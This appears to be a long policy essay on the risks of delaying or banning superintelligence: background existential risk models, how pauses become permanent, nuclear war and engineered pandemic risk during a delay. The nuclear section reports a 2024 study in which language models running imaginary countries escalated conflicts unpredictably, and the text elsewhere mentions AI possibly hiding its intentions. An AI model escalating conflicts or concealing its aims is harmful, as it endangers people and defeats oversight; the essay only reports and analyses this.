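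The models also assume that whoever decides when to launch cares about all of humanity. Binder pointed out that a government would count threats to its own survival. A government that feared destruction in a nuclear war might act as if h were 1% when the existential risk was only 0.1%. It would launch after eight years, when AI risk reached 9%, and humanity's chance of success would be about 90% instead of 96%.

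Binder worried that publishing a safety technique could do harm if it made AI just safe enough for a selfish government to launch but not safe enough for everyone else. His model only partly supports this, because the same government would eventually have launched anyway, once AI risk had fallen to a level it accepted. The technique does harm only if the extra time without it would have brought something better, such as a treaty.

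Competition can remove the incentive to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals racing to deploy AI that could cause a catastrophe. Because the catastrophe would harm them all equally, whoever caused it, its size does not affect when they choose to deploy. A government might agree that a 30-year wait would be best for the world and still deploy as soon as it could, unless it had some assurance that its rivals were waiting too.

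## Whether a permanent halt would itself be fatal

A permanent ban on superintelligence would leave humanity permanently exposed to other dangers, and a danger that never goes away will strike eventually. The economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner develop this idea mathematically in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). Their conclusion applies to a permanent halt to all technology, much less to a ban on AI alone, and hardly at all to a delay of a few decades.

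### The area under the hazard curve

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a hazard rate that depends only on how advanced technology is. At any level, some inventions, such as the means to engineer pathogens, make an existential catastrophe more likely, while others, such as vaccines, make it less likely. They assume that the combined hazard is never exactly zero and that technology would normally keep advancing without limit.

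On a graph of the hazard rate against time, the area under the curve up to a given year is the cumulative hazard, X. The chance of surviving to that year is e^(−X), so an area of 0.1 gives a 90% chance of survival and an area of 3 gives 5%. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the total area is finite, which means the hazard must fall towards zero quickly enough to keep the area finite.

If technology stops advancing, the yearly risk of existential catastrophe stays constant. As long as that risk is above zero, it accumulates without limit, and the chance of survival falls towards zero.

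The same picture shows why they favour speed. Each level of technology adds to the area its hazard rate multiplied by the time people spend at that level. A society that advances twice as fast spends half as long at every level, which halves the total area even though new dangers arrive sooner. If the area is infinite, a temporary speed-up makes no difference because catastrophe is certain either way. On these assumptions, faster progress can lower total risk but never raise it.

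Trammell and Aschenbrenner also imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards again. If, for illustration, that century carried a 5% chance of existential catastrophe, living through it ten times would carry about a 40% chance, and enough repetitions would make catastrophe nearly certain. A ban on AI would be much less dangerous than such a reset, because people would keep the vaccines, treaties and experience of past crises they have gained since 1924.

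### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain why the hazard could fall by adding a government that can give up consumption to reduce risk. They find that the hazard may rise and then fall, following an "existential risk Kuznets curve". This is named after the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once its people can afford clean air.

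In their model, A is the most that people could consume with existing technology, and x is the share they do consume after giving up the rest for safety. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant, α is positive, and β is greater than both α and 1. In their main example, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling A then doubles the hazard if x stays the same. But if people keep their old standard of living and spend the whole gain on safety, x halves, which divides the hazard by four. Overall, the hazard falls by half.

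Whether people would choose to devote enough resources to safety depends on how much they value extra consumption as they get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is above 1, each doubling of consumption adds less to well-being than the one before. A rich society then gains little from consuming more and has a great deal to lose from extinction, so it devotes an ever larger share of its resources to safety, and the hazard falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of lasting. If γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is certain eventually, even under the policy the government considers best.

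Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5, in line with standard estimates, and today's hazard at about 0.1% a year. With technology growing by 2% a year, the hazard rises for roughly another 25 years before it falls, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, freezing all technology for ten years and then resuming would lower it by about 0.6 points, and a permanent freeze would lower it to zero.

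Progress that was too slow would also be fatal in this model. If technology improved by the same amount every year instead of the same percentage, the hazard would eventually decline, but not fast enough to keep the area under the hazard curve finite.

The revised version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), finds that the speed of technological progress that minimises risk is usually above zero and may easily be high. Passages quoted in *Strategy* (2026), by the business newsletter 2PM, add that this speed may have an upper limit if running dangerous experiments faster raises the risk more than proportionally. 2PM concludes that pausing technology merely increases exposure to danger, but the model does not support so broad a claim. It rules out a permanent halt to everything, but it cannot show whether a ten-year pause in one technology would help.

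### How long "certain in the end" is

At a constant hazard rate h, the chance of catastrophe reaches p after −ln(1 − p)/h years.

| | Hazard of 0.1% a year | Hazard of 0.01% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe within 100 years | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| Chance within 1,000 years | 63% | 9.5% |
| Time until the chance reaches 50% | 690 years | 6,900 years |
| Time until it reaches 95% | 3,000 years | 30,000 years |
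| Time until it reaches 99% | 4,600 years | 46,000 years |

Someone who cares mainly about people now alive and their grandchildren has little reason to fear a catastrophe that becomes certain only over thousands of years. In slides for a January 2025 talk on the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) accept that concern for the short term can justify slowing technology. Over a single century, how the background risk compares with the risk from AI depends on the annual rate. At 0.1% a year, the background risk during a hundred-year ban would be about the same as Ord's 10% estimate for AI, and at 0.01% it would be about a tenth of that.

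The answer changes for someone who, like Bostrom in 2003, counts all the lives people could live over billions of years. Extinction after 30,000 years is then almost as bad as extinction tomorrow. On that view, even a risky attempt at superintelligence is better than a ban that never ends, provided that success would bring lasting safety.

The higher rate is close to the non-AI hazard in Ord's table. It fits poorly with a world where all technology has stopped, because much of that hazard depends on things nobody has invented yet. Readers raised this problem in 2019 and 2020 in comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), Aschenbrenner's forum post presenting his first draft. One of them removed future inventions from Ord's figures and got a risk of 0.3% to 4% a century. Trammell replied that Ord's risk lies mostly in developments later this century. He guessed that most of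 today's hazard comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles, and suggested that halting growth might cut it from 1% a century to 0.8%. He meant these numbers only as an illustration, but at 0.8% a century the cumulative chance of catastrophe would take about 8,600 years to reach 50%.

A rate near 0.01% a year is therefore more plausible for a complete standstill. If biotechnology and other fields keep advancing, a rate near 0.1% fits better, but the flat-line argument doesn't apply in that case.

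### What would keep changing under a ban

A permanent halt need not be fatal if people keep getting better at managing the dangers they already have. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard at time t is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x = 1/(1 + t)² falls as policies and tools improve, regardless of A. If A stays at 1 forever, the total area under the hazard curve is 1 and the chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−1), or 37%. If A grows with the square root of 1 + t, the area is 2 and the chance is 14%. If A grows in proportion to 1 + t or faster, the area is infinite and the chance is zero. The numbers are arbitrary, but in this example halting technology is the safest of the three paths.

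The hazard can fall slowly and still leave a good chance of surviving indefinitely. If the annual hazard starts at h and falls by a small fraction r of its value each year, its sum over all future years is about h/r. A hazard that started at 0.1% and fell by 1% a year would add up to 0.1, which gives about a 90% chance of surviving indefinitely. If it fell by only 0.1% a year, the sum would be 1 and the chance about 37%.

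Governments have made this kind of progress before, cutting the world's nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000 today, mostly through political decisions. But the hazard would have to keep falling indefinitely. If it levelled off at 0.001% a year, catastrophe would again be certain eventually, though it would take another 69,000 years for its probability to reach 50%. Institutions also weaken, as the expiry of New START showed, and no government has kept improving for a thousand years.

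A ban on AI would also leave most other technology free to advance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that their result applies only when all technologies speed up or slow down together. Supporting vaccines while discouraging work that helps people engineer pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than any such uniform change. Their main example also assumes growth of 2% a year, about as fast as rich countries grew for many decades before advanced AI. A world that banned superintelligence and kept growing at that pace would look more like their hopeful case than their stagnant one.

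That growth might not last. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill warns that falling birth rates could shrink the number of researchers while new ideas become harder to find. A ban lasting centuries could then lead to the stagnation that Trammell and Aschenbrenner fear, because it would rule out AI systems that might have done the missing researchers' work.

Some risks come only from developing new technology, so they end as soon as development stops. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this transition risk by making the hazard depend on the speed of technological change raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, each new technology carries a fixed risk whenever people develop it, like a turn in Russian roulette. The speed of development then doesn't change the total risk, but stopping avoids the risk from every technology not yet developed. If ζ is greater than 1, faster development adds risk unless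 better safety policy offsets it. Policy may do so because some precautions protect against many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new pathogens, for example, costs the same however many laboratories might leak.

When all the risk is transition risk, they find that complete stagnation is the safest path. Building superintelligence is mostly a transition risk, so the part of their work that best fits AI supports a halt. Their argument against a halt applies to nuclear weapons and other dangers that already exist.

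### Whether the time of perils would end

Carl Sagan and Derek Parfit, like Ord, thought humanity was in a temporary "time of perils". The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the danger will end and thinks supporters of the idea have given few good arguments. Riley Harris's *Summary* of Thorstad's work reports that he considers the Kuznets curve the best of them. But he objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version ties risk to consumption, when the most worrying risks probably come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the 2024 model answers this objection because risk in it rises directly with technology.

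Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, raises an objection that is harder to answer. In a passage quoted under Aschenbrenner's 2019 post, Shulman points out that the model treats the world as one decision-maker choosing between consumption and safety. Such a decision-maker would have built no nuclear arsenals and stopped Covid-19 early. Real governments suffer only part of the harm from a global catastrophe, and however rich they are, they may take risks for fear of falling behind a rival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result, but they think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting.

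There is some evidence that wealth leads to caution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the growing share of spending that goes to health and a sharp rise in research on alternative energy. Health care mostly benefits the people who receive it, so spending on it shows little about willingness to protect the whole world. Energy research is better evidence, although governments also fund it because they want cheap and secure power. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, or around one dollar in every 850,000 of economic output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly underestimates what people sacrifice for safety, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and precautions taken for other reasons.

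If Thorstad is right, the case against a permanent halt is weaker. When danger never ends, humanity is doomed with or without a ban, so a ban does not reduce its chance of long-run survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that where catastrophe is certain anyway, stopping at a fairly safe level of technology can even lengthen civilisation's life expectancy. So even if a permanent halt would be fatal, that is a reason to avoid one only if the alternative has a real chance of leading to lasting safety.

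Their argument also assumes that the hazard at each level of technology is fixed in advance. A reader commenting on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that people can lower this hazard by spending a larger share of resources on safety, without slowing growth. The same reader thinks the argument for speed may fail if risk is low today and AI would raise it to a very high peak. Supporters of a delay want to use the time to lower that peak, which is the benefit that Binder's model measures.

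### How a pause could become permanent

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett) put the chance of an indefinite ban at 10% to 50%. He meant legal restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years and have no predictable end. Governments could write such a ban into law, keep extending a temporary one, or set safety rules so strict that nobody could meet them.

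Each route has a precedent. Many countries have banned human cloning indefinitely. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear plants for three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. In the United States, nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990, which Barnett attributes partly to regulation. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* goes further, saying the US nuclear regulator prevented all new plants from 1975 to 2023. This is an exaggeration, since dozens of reactors opened early in that period, but the case shows how a regulator can come close to a ban without declaring one.

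Other moratoria ended quickly. Biologists lifted their 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research within about a year, and the US government ended its 2014 pause on funding some dangerous virus research after three years. The Soviet Union broke the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests in 1961, two years before a treaty banned tests above ground, although Barnett counts it among the moratoria that became permanent. These cases are too few and too varied to support a precise probability.

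Barnett expects governments to extend an AI pause by default, because nobody can prove that an AI is not hiding its intentions and a growing compute overhang would make lifting the pause more frightening each year. Bostrom suggests that governments might set a launch date and then keep postponing it, like a swimmer who decides to enter cold water but puts it off each time the moment comes. The people in charge at any given time might also be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

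Both writers worry about what a long ban would require. Barnett estimated that people might eventually train human-level AI with about 10^24 operations, which cost roughly $1 million when he wrote. If computing prices kept halving every two to three years, even a tenfold increase in the price of hardware would delay developers by only about a decade. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers as well as large data centres, and suppress research on algorithms. He concluded, with some uncertainty, that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state, and that the distrust and corruption it created could outlast the ban.

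A permanent worldwide tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, so the risk of one belongs in the same calculation as nuclear war and pandemics. Nobody has a good estimate of the chance that enforcing a ban would produce such a tyranny, but if it were 1% over fifty years, that would equal about ten years of background risk at 0.1% a year, or a hundred years at 0.01%.

The risk that a pause becomes permanent also depends on who imposes it. Bostrom worries least about a leading developer that pauses alone, because its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A tightly enforced global agreement is the most likely to become permanent, since nobody could continue the work elsewhere. Loose enforcement would avoid that problem but leave AI development to secret projects and the least cooperative states.

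Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI policy researcher, replied to Barnett that people and governments would almost certainly give up a pause before accepting totalitarian rule. Barnett answered that about a quarter of humanity already lives under closed autocracies. Stein-Perlman's point is stronger for democracies that would have to create new surveillance powers than for governments that already have them. It also implies that a ban is more likely to collapse than to last forever, as Kokotajlo and Alexander expect.

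### Ways out of a ban

Most advocates of a halt do not want it to be permanent. MIRI's draft treaty and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement include exit conditions. David Manheim, who took part in the 2023 debate, wanted permanent restrictions only on systems that nobody could show to be safe. He compared this with banning nuclear tests while allowing the laboratory work that makes power stations safer. The argument from stagnation applies most directly to PauseAI's treaty, if alignment proved impossible, and to the permanent ban in Sanders and Casar's bill, although a later Congress could repeal that ban.

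Conditions for ending a ban help only if someone can meet them. Barnett doubted that companies could prove an AI safe within decades, or perhaps centuries. Strong evidence of safety, such as years of successful predictions about how AI systems behave, would be easier to provide than proof, but some risk would remain when the ban ended.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest making people more intelligent before building superintelligence. Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually, with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. Such people might solve alignment, or at least recognise when a proposed solution would fail.

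Raising human intelligence genetically would take a long time. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that choosing the best of several embryos would raise IQ by only about 2.5 points on average. Better genetic data may have increased that figure, but producing geniuses would probably require large-scale gene editing that nobody can yet do safely. If scientists needed ten years to develop it and the children needed 25 to grow up and train, the AI ban would have to last at least 35 years. The total background risk over that time would be about 3.4% if the annual risk were 0.1%, or 0.35% if it were 0.01%. Many countries also prohibit editing the genes of future children and would have to lift those bans first. Barnett cites these prohibitions as examples of moratoria that may never end.

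An indefinite ban is much less dangerous than a permanent one if it has a reasonable chance of ending safely. Suppose that each year there is a chance q that the ban ends safely and a chance h that an existential catastrophe happens first. If both stay constant, the chance that the ban eventually ends safely is about q/(q + h). With q at 2% and h at 0.1%, that chance is 95%. If there is also a 1% chance each year that the ban becomes impossible to lift, the chance of a safe end drops to 65%. Reducing h to zero would then raise it only to 67%.

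## Nuclear war during a long AI delay

Based on the largest survey of experts and forecasters, the chance of a nuclear war killing more than ten million people during a twenty-year AI delay is roughly 1% to 5%. Human extinction from such a war is far less likely. A delay could also change the risk, because AI affects how secure governments think their weapons are and how quickly they expect to have to use them.

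### How the danger builds up

Nuclear risk accumulates because crises and false alarms keep happening. If they happen c times a year on average, and each has a chance q of leading to nuclear war, the hazard rate is about c × q. One serious crisis every ten years, with a 2% chance of war each time, would give a rate of 0.2% a year. An arms race can raise both c and q.

During the Cold War, leaders worried mostly about a large, deliberate attack. James Scouras of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory says historical evidence released since then, including many close calls, accidents and misunderstandings, shows that war was more likely to start in other ways. In November 1979, American officers saw what looked like a massive Soviet attack because a training program was running on a live warning computer. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American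 missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, so his superiors might easily have believed a warning.

Close calls still happen. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that in May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, though both countries then took steps to avoid escalation.

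Governments can easily leave a low yearly risk to someone else. At 0.25% a year, a government in office for four years faces only about a 1% chance of disaster. Rendall (2022) argues in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* that each government and generation may therefore fail to act.

### Arsenals and arms control in late 2026

SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the world's weapons, estimates that nine states had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles kept on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The world total has fallen since the Cold War because Russia and the United States dismantled old warheads faster than anyone deployed new ones. SIPRI expects the total to start rising in the coming years.

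China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. It has about 620 warheads and has loaded hundreds of missiles into three new silo fields. By about 2030 it could have as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States, but even 1,000 warheads would be only about a quarter of either country's stockpile. American advocates of a larger arsenal cite China's build-up as a reason to deploy more warheads. France has also ordered an increase in its own arsenal.

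No treaty now limits American and Russian nuclear forces. New START, which allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. By August there was no dialogue, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. In September a Kremlin spokesman said that talks were overdue and would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

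On 19 November, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, notes that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made the same vow in 1985. They followed it with a treaty two years later.

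### What experts and forecasters expect by 2045

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), published by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, is the largest survey of nuclear experts' forecasts so far. It asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people before 2045. Participants answered one survey about the risk and its causes, and another a month later about policies. The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

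The median expert put the chance at 5% and the median superforecaster at 1%. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%. A sample of the American public gave a median of 10%. Participants thought Russia and NATO were the most likely to cause such a catastrophe, but they spread the risk fairly evenly across five rivalries, including China and the United States, and India and Pakistan.

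Respondents to the second survey estimated how much six policies would reduce the risk and how likely governments were to adopt them. The table gives the median answers.

| Policy | Cut in risk: experts | Cut in risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption: experts | Chance of adoption: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
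| "Failsafe reviews", in which each state looks for ways it could launch by mistake | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| AI risk assessment | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| Ending the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Ratifying the ban on nuclear tests | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| Treaty to stop making fissile material for weapons | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | – | – |

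Both groups ranked the crisis network and the failsafe reviews highest. About one in ten thought that ending the president's sole authority would increase the danger, mainly by slowing the American response in a crisis. Separately, 25 experts considered a new US–Russian treaty like New START and gave a median estimate that it would cut the risk by 20%. The median participant expected summits between adversaries to make no difference, which is a reason not to expect much from the Shenzhen summit.

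Few participants in Williams and colleagues' survey came from Russia, China or the Koreas, and the participants gave their forecasts before New START expired. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* describes most estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war as largely intuition and warns that researchers often cannot tell whether a proposed measure, such as cutting arsenals, would raise or lower the risk. The survey collects a lot of careful intuition but cannot remove that uncertainty.

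### Ten, twenty and forty years of waiting

The experts' 5% probability works out to about 0.25% a year over the roughly twenty years to 2045, and the superforecasters' 1% to about 0.05% a year.

The historical record gives a rough check. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945. A common estimate for the yearly rate of something that has not happened in n years is 0.5/(n + 1), which gives 0.6%. This covers any use in war, including a single small weapon. The record is weak evidence, since even a rate of 3.6% a year would have left a 5% chance of 81 years without nuclear use. If the true rate is 0.6%, the experts' forecast implies that about four in ten cases of nuclear use would lead to more than ten million deaths, and the superforecasters' implies about one in twelve.

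| Yearly hazard | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05%: more than 10 million deaths, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.25%: more than 10 million deaths, experts | 2.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.6%: any use in war, from the record since 1945 | 5.8% | 11.3% | 21.4% |

The risk will vary from year to year. The experts' median chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 was 25%, and they thought an invasion would make a nuclear catastrophe before 2045 about 2.3 times as likely. Since 0.25 × 2.3 is about 0.58, more than half of the risk they estimated falls in the 25% of scenarios where China invades. This calculation is rough, partly because only 36 experts answered the second question. But it suggests that the nuclear danger during a delay depends at least as much on whether the great powers fight as on how long the delay lasts.

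### From nuclear war to famine and extinction

Blast, fire and radiation could kill hundreds of millions of people, but most of the world's population would survive. The death toll could rise much higher mainly through effects on the climate. Burning cities produce soot, and if the fires are fierce enough, they carry it above the rain clouds. Sunlight then warms the soot, which rises further into the stratosphere and can block sunlight for years. Temperatures and rainfall drop, harvests fail, and people starve even in countries that were not bombed.

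In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues modelled how different amounts of soot from a nuclear war would affect the climate, crops and fisheries. Assuming that international trade in food would stop, they estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could starve more than two billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than five billion. In their simulation of the larger war, about 150 million tonnes of soot cut the calories from the world's crops by about 90% within a few years.

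The main dispute is over how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from an exchange of 100 small weapons between India and Pakistan. They found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to wash it out, so the climate hardly changed. Alan Robock, who has modelled nuclear winter for decades and worked on the *Nature Food* study, and two colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had simulated an area with too little to burn and had stopped the simulation too soon. In 2020 a team led by Benjamin Wagman at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that the outcome depends heavily on how much combustible material the targets contain. Nobody can settle the question by experiment. Large forest fires have lifted smoke into the stratosphere, which supports part of the theory, but city fires may behave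 differently.

Extinction remains unlikely even if the more pessimistic models are right. Xia and colleagues' worst case would leave roughly a billion people alive. Australia and New Zealand would do much better than most places, because they grow a lot of food relative to their populations and the surrounding ocean would moderate the cold. Most of the soot would fall out of the atmosphere within about a decade. People could eat grain now fed to animals, and grow seaweed and other foods that need less light or warmth. Something else would have to kill the survivors on every continent and remote island for humanity to go extinct.

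In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast for nuclear extinction by 2100 implies about a 0.02% chance over twenty years. The nuclear specialists' forecast implies about 0.14%. Both leave out a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, which Denkenberger's much higher estimate includes.

### What a delay would change

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. Submarines provide much of that confidence because they are hard to find. AI that combined faint signals from sonar, satellites and underwater drones might find them. A government that feared for its submarines might keep more missiles on alert or plan to fire them sooner.

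An attacker would need to find every submarine at sea, because a single survivor could destroy dozens of targets. If a country has ten at sea and its enemy has a 90% chance of locating each one independently, the chance of locating all ten is only 35%. Britain and France usually keep only one at sea, so they are more vulnerable. The median participant in Williams and colleagues' survey would not have changed their forecast of catastrophe if submarines became easier to detect by 2030. A moratorium might not prevent better detection, because tracking submarines is a task for narrow AI, which most proposals leave legal.

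A delay would do more to reduce the risk of war from a race for decisive superiority. If a government believed a rival was months away from a superintelligence able to find every missile launcher, break into command networks and design a nearly perfect missile defence, it might threaten or start a war while its own weapons still worked. During an effective moratorium no country would be that close, although suspected cheating or attempts to enforce the ban could still cause crises. The danger would return when the moratorium ended, unless the rivals had used the time to agree on how to build superintelligence without threatening each other.

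A delay would leave much else unchanged. China would keep filling its missile silos, and the United States would keep building Golden Dome, a missile-defence system that SIPRI reports could cost $1.2 trillion. Armed forces would keep the AI they already use to study satellite images, pick targets and guide drones. Such drones can threaten nuclear forces without further progress in AI. In June 2025, Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia to destroy bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons, and its security service said the drones combined AI with human control.

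Existing AI could also spread further into the systems that warn of attacks and carry launch orders. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) found that the barriers to this were falling significantly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI may shorten the time available to respond to a threat and make failures harder to correct. It recommends independent reviews, audit logs and tests of how people work with the AI, all of which governments could adopt during a moratorium.

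A moratorium might keep flawed AI systems in military use for longer. In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of imaginary countries, and all five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. Those models are now obsolete, but under a ban on training new ones, armed forces would have to rely for decades on whatever models existed when the ban began. They would at least have time to learn those models' weaknesses.

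### The Trump–Xi agreement on military AI

During the Shenzhen trip, Trump and Xi also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions made with AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the agreement in a television interview on 20 November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start unless a human is involved. The first wording would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the others might not.

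Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Bessent did not define a major operation, or say whether an "involved" person must approve an attack or merely be able to stop it. The agreement also leaves open whether AI may issue warnings of attack or recommend a response. A general with five minutes to act on an AI's warning, and no other source of information, would be involved in the decision but could do little to correct a mistake. Neither government has described a way to check that the other complies.

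In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was narrower than the new agreement, but its meaning was clearer, and in that respect it was more useful. The new agreement could still matter if officials turn it into rules. In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and diplomats could define the terms there. An AI delay would give them longer to do it before much more capable systems arrived.

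### Whether advanced AI would have prevented war

The case against delay is that advanced AI might have made nuclear war much less likely. It could compare data from many sensors to catch false alarms, help inspectors count hidden weapons, or find a settlement that human negotiators had missed. A superintelligence might even make nuclear weapons useless. If its arrival would have ended the risk, a twenty-year delay adds the full risk for those years, which is 4.9% at the experts' rate or 1.0% at the superforecasters'.

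The claim about inspection has some historical support. In 1961 American spy satellites showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many officials had feared. From 1972, arms-control treaties relied on satellites to check compliance. AI that could find mobile missile launchers might similarly allow stricter treaties, but it would also show an attacker where to aim. Whether it made war less likely would depend on who had it and what they had agreed beforehand.

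The current obstacles to arms control are political rather than technical. Russia and the United States inspected each other's forces for years under New START and still let it expire, and China refuses three-way reductions because of the size of its arsenal, not because of doubts about verification. Leaders who ignore their own diplomats' advice might also ignore an AI's. No direct evidence supports the claim that a superintelligence would make nuclear weapons useless. If the claim were true, the months before such a system was ready could be the most dangerous of all, because rivals would know that they were about to lose their deterrent.

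The two policies that survey participants favoured most, the crisis network and the failsafe reviews, do not require advanced AI. The median expert expected the risk to halve if governments adopted all six policies. In that case, a twenty-year delay with the policies would carry about the same nuclear risk as a ten-year delay without them.

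## Engineered pandemics during a long AI delay

Governments can guard the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. Making a dangerous pathogen mostly requires ordinary laboratory equipment, purchased DNA and skill, which all become easier to get as biology advances. The risk of an engineered pandemic could therefore change more during a twenty-year AI delay than the risk of nuclear war. Whether it rises or falls will depend largely on whether governments use the time to install existing defences.

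### What raises the yearly risk

Laboratories paid companies several dollars per letter of genetic code for made-to-order DNA around 2000, and less than ten cents by the late 2010s. Specialised facilities once did nearly all DNA synthesis. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), commercial suppliers and benchtop machines now make it widely accessible. Techniques that once needed a leading laboratory also become routine for graduate students. Very few people want to cause a pandemic, but if the number of people able to cause one doubles every ten years and nothing else changes, the risk of an attack also doubles every ten years.

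A laboratory accident could start a pandemic without anyone intending harm. In 1977 an influenza strain that had been absent for about twenty years reappeared and spread around the world, and most researchers who have studied it suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The SARS virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing after the 2003 outbreak had ended. If more laboratories handle dangerous pathogens, there will be more accidents unless safety improves at least as fast.

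States have the most resources for making biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The US government believes that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes today. State programmes already employ experts, so AI probably helps them proportionally less than it helps amateurs. These programmes could grow during an AI moratorium if great-power relations worsened.

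### How much forecasters think AI adds

A moratorium would begin with capable AI models already in use. The best-known estimate of how much they add to the risk of a human-caused epidemic comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028. Participants then revised their answers for thirteen scenarios about what language models could do, and for others about safeguards. The table gives the median expert's answers and the twenty-year chance each implies if the yearly risk stays constant.

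| Scenario | Chance in 2028 | Over 20 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 5.8% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 26% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% | 22% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% | 7.7% |

Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. But the institute ran a comparison jointly with SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

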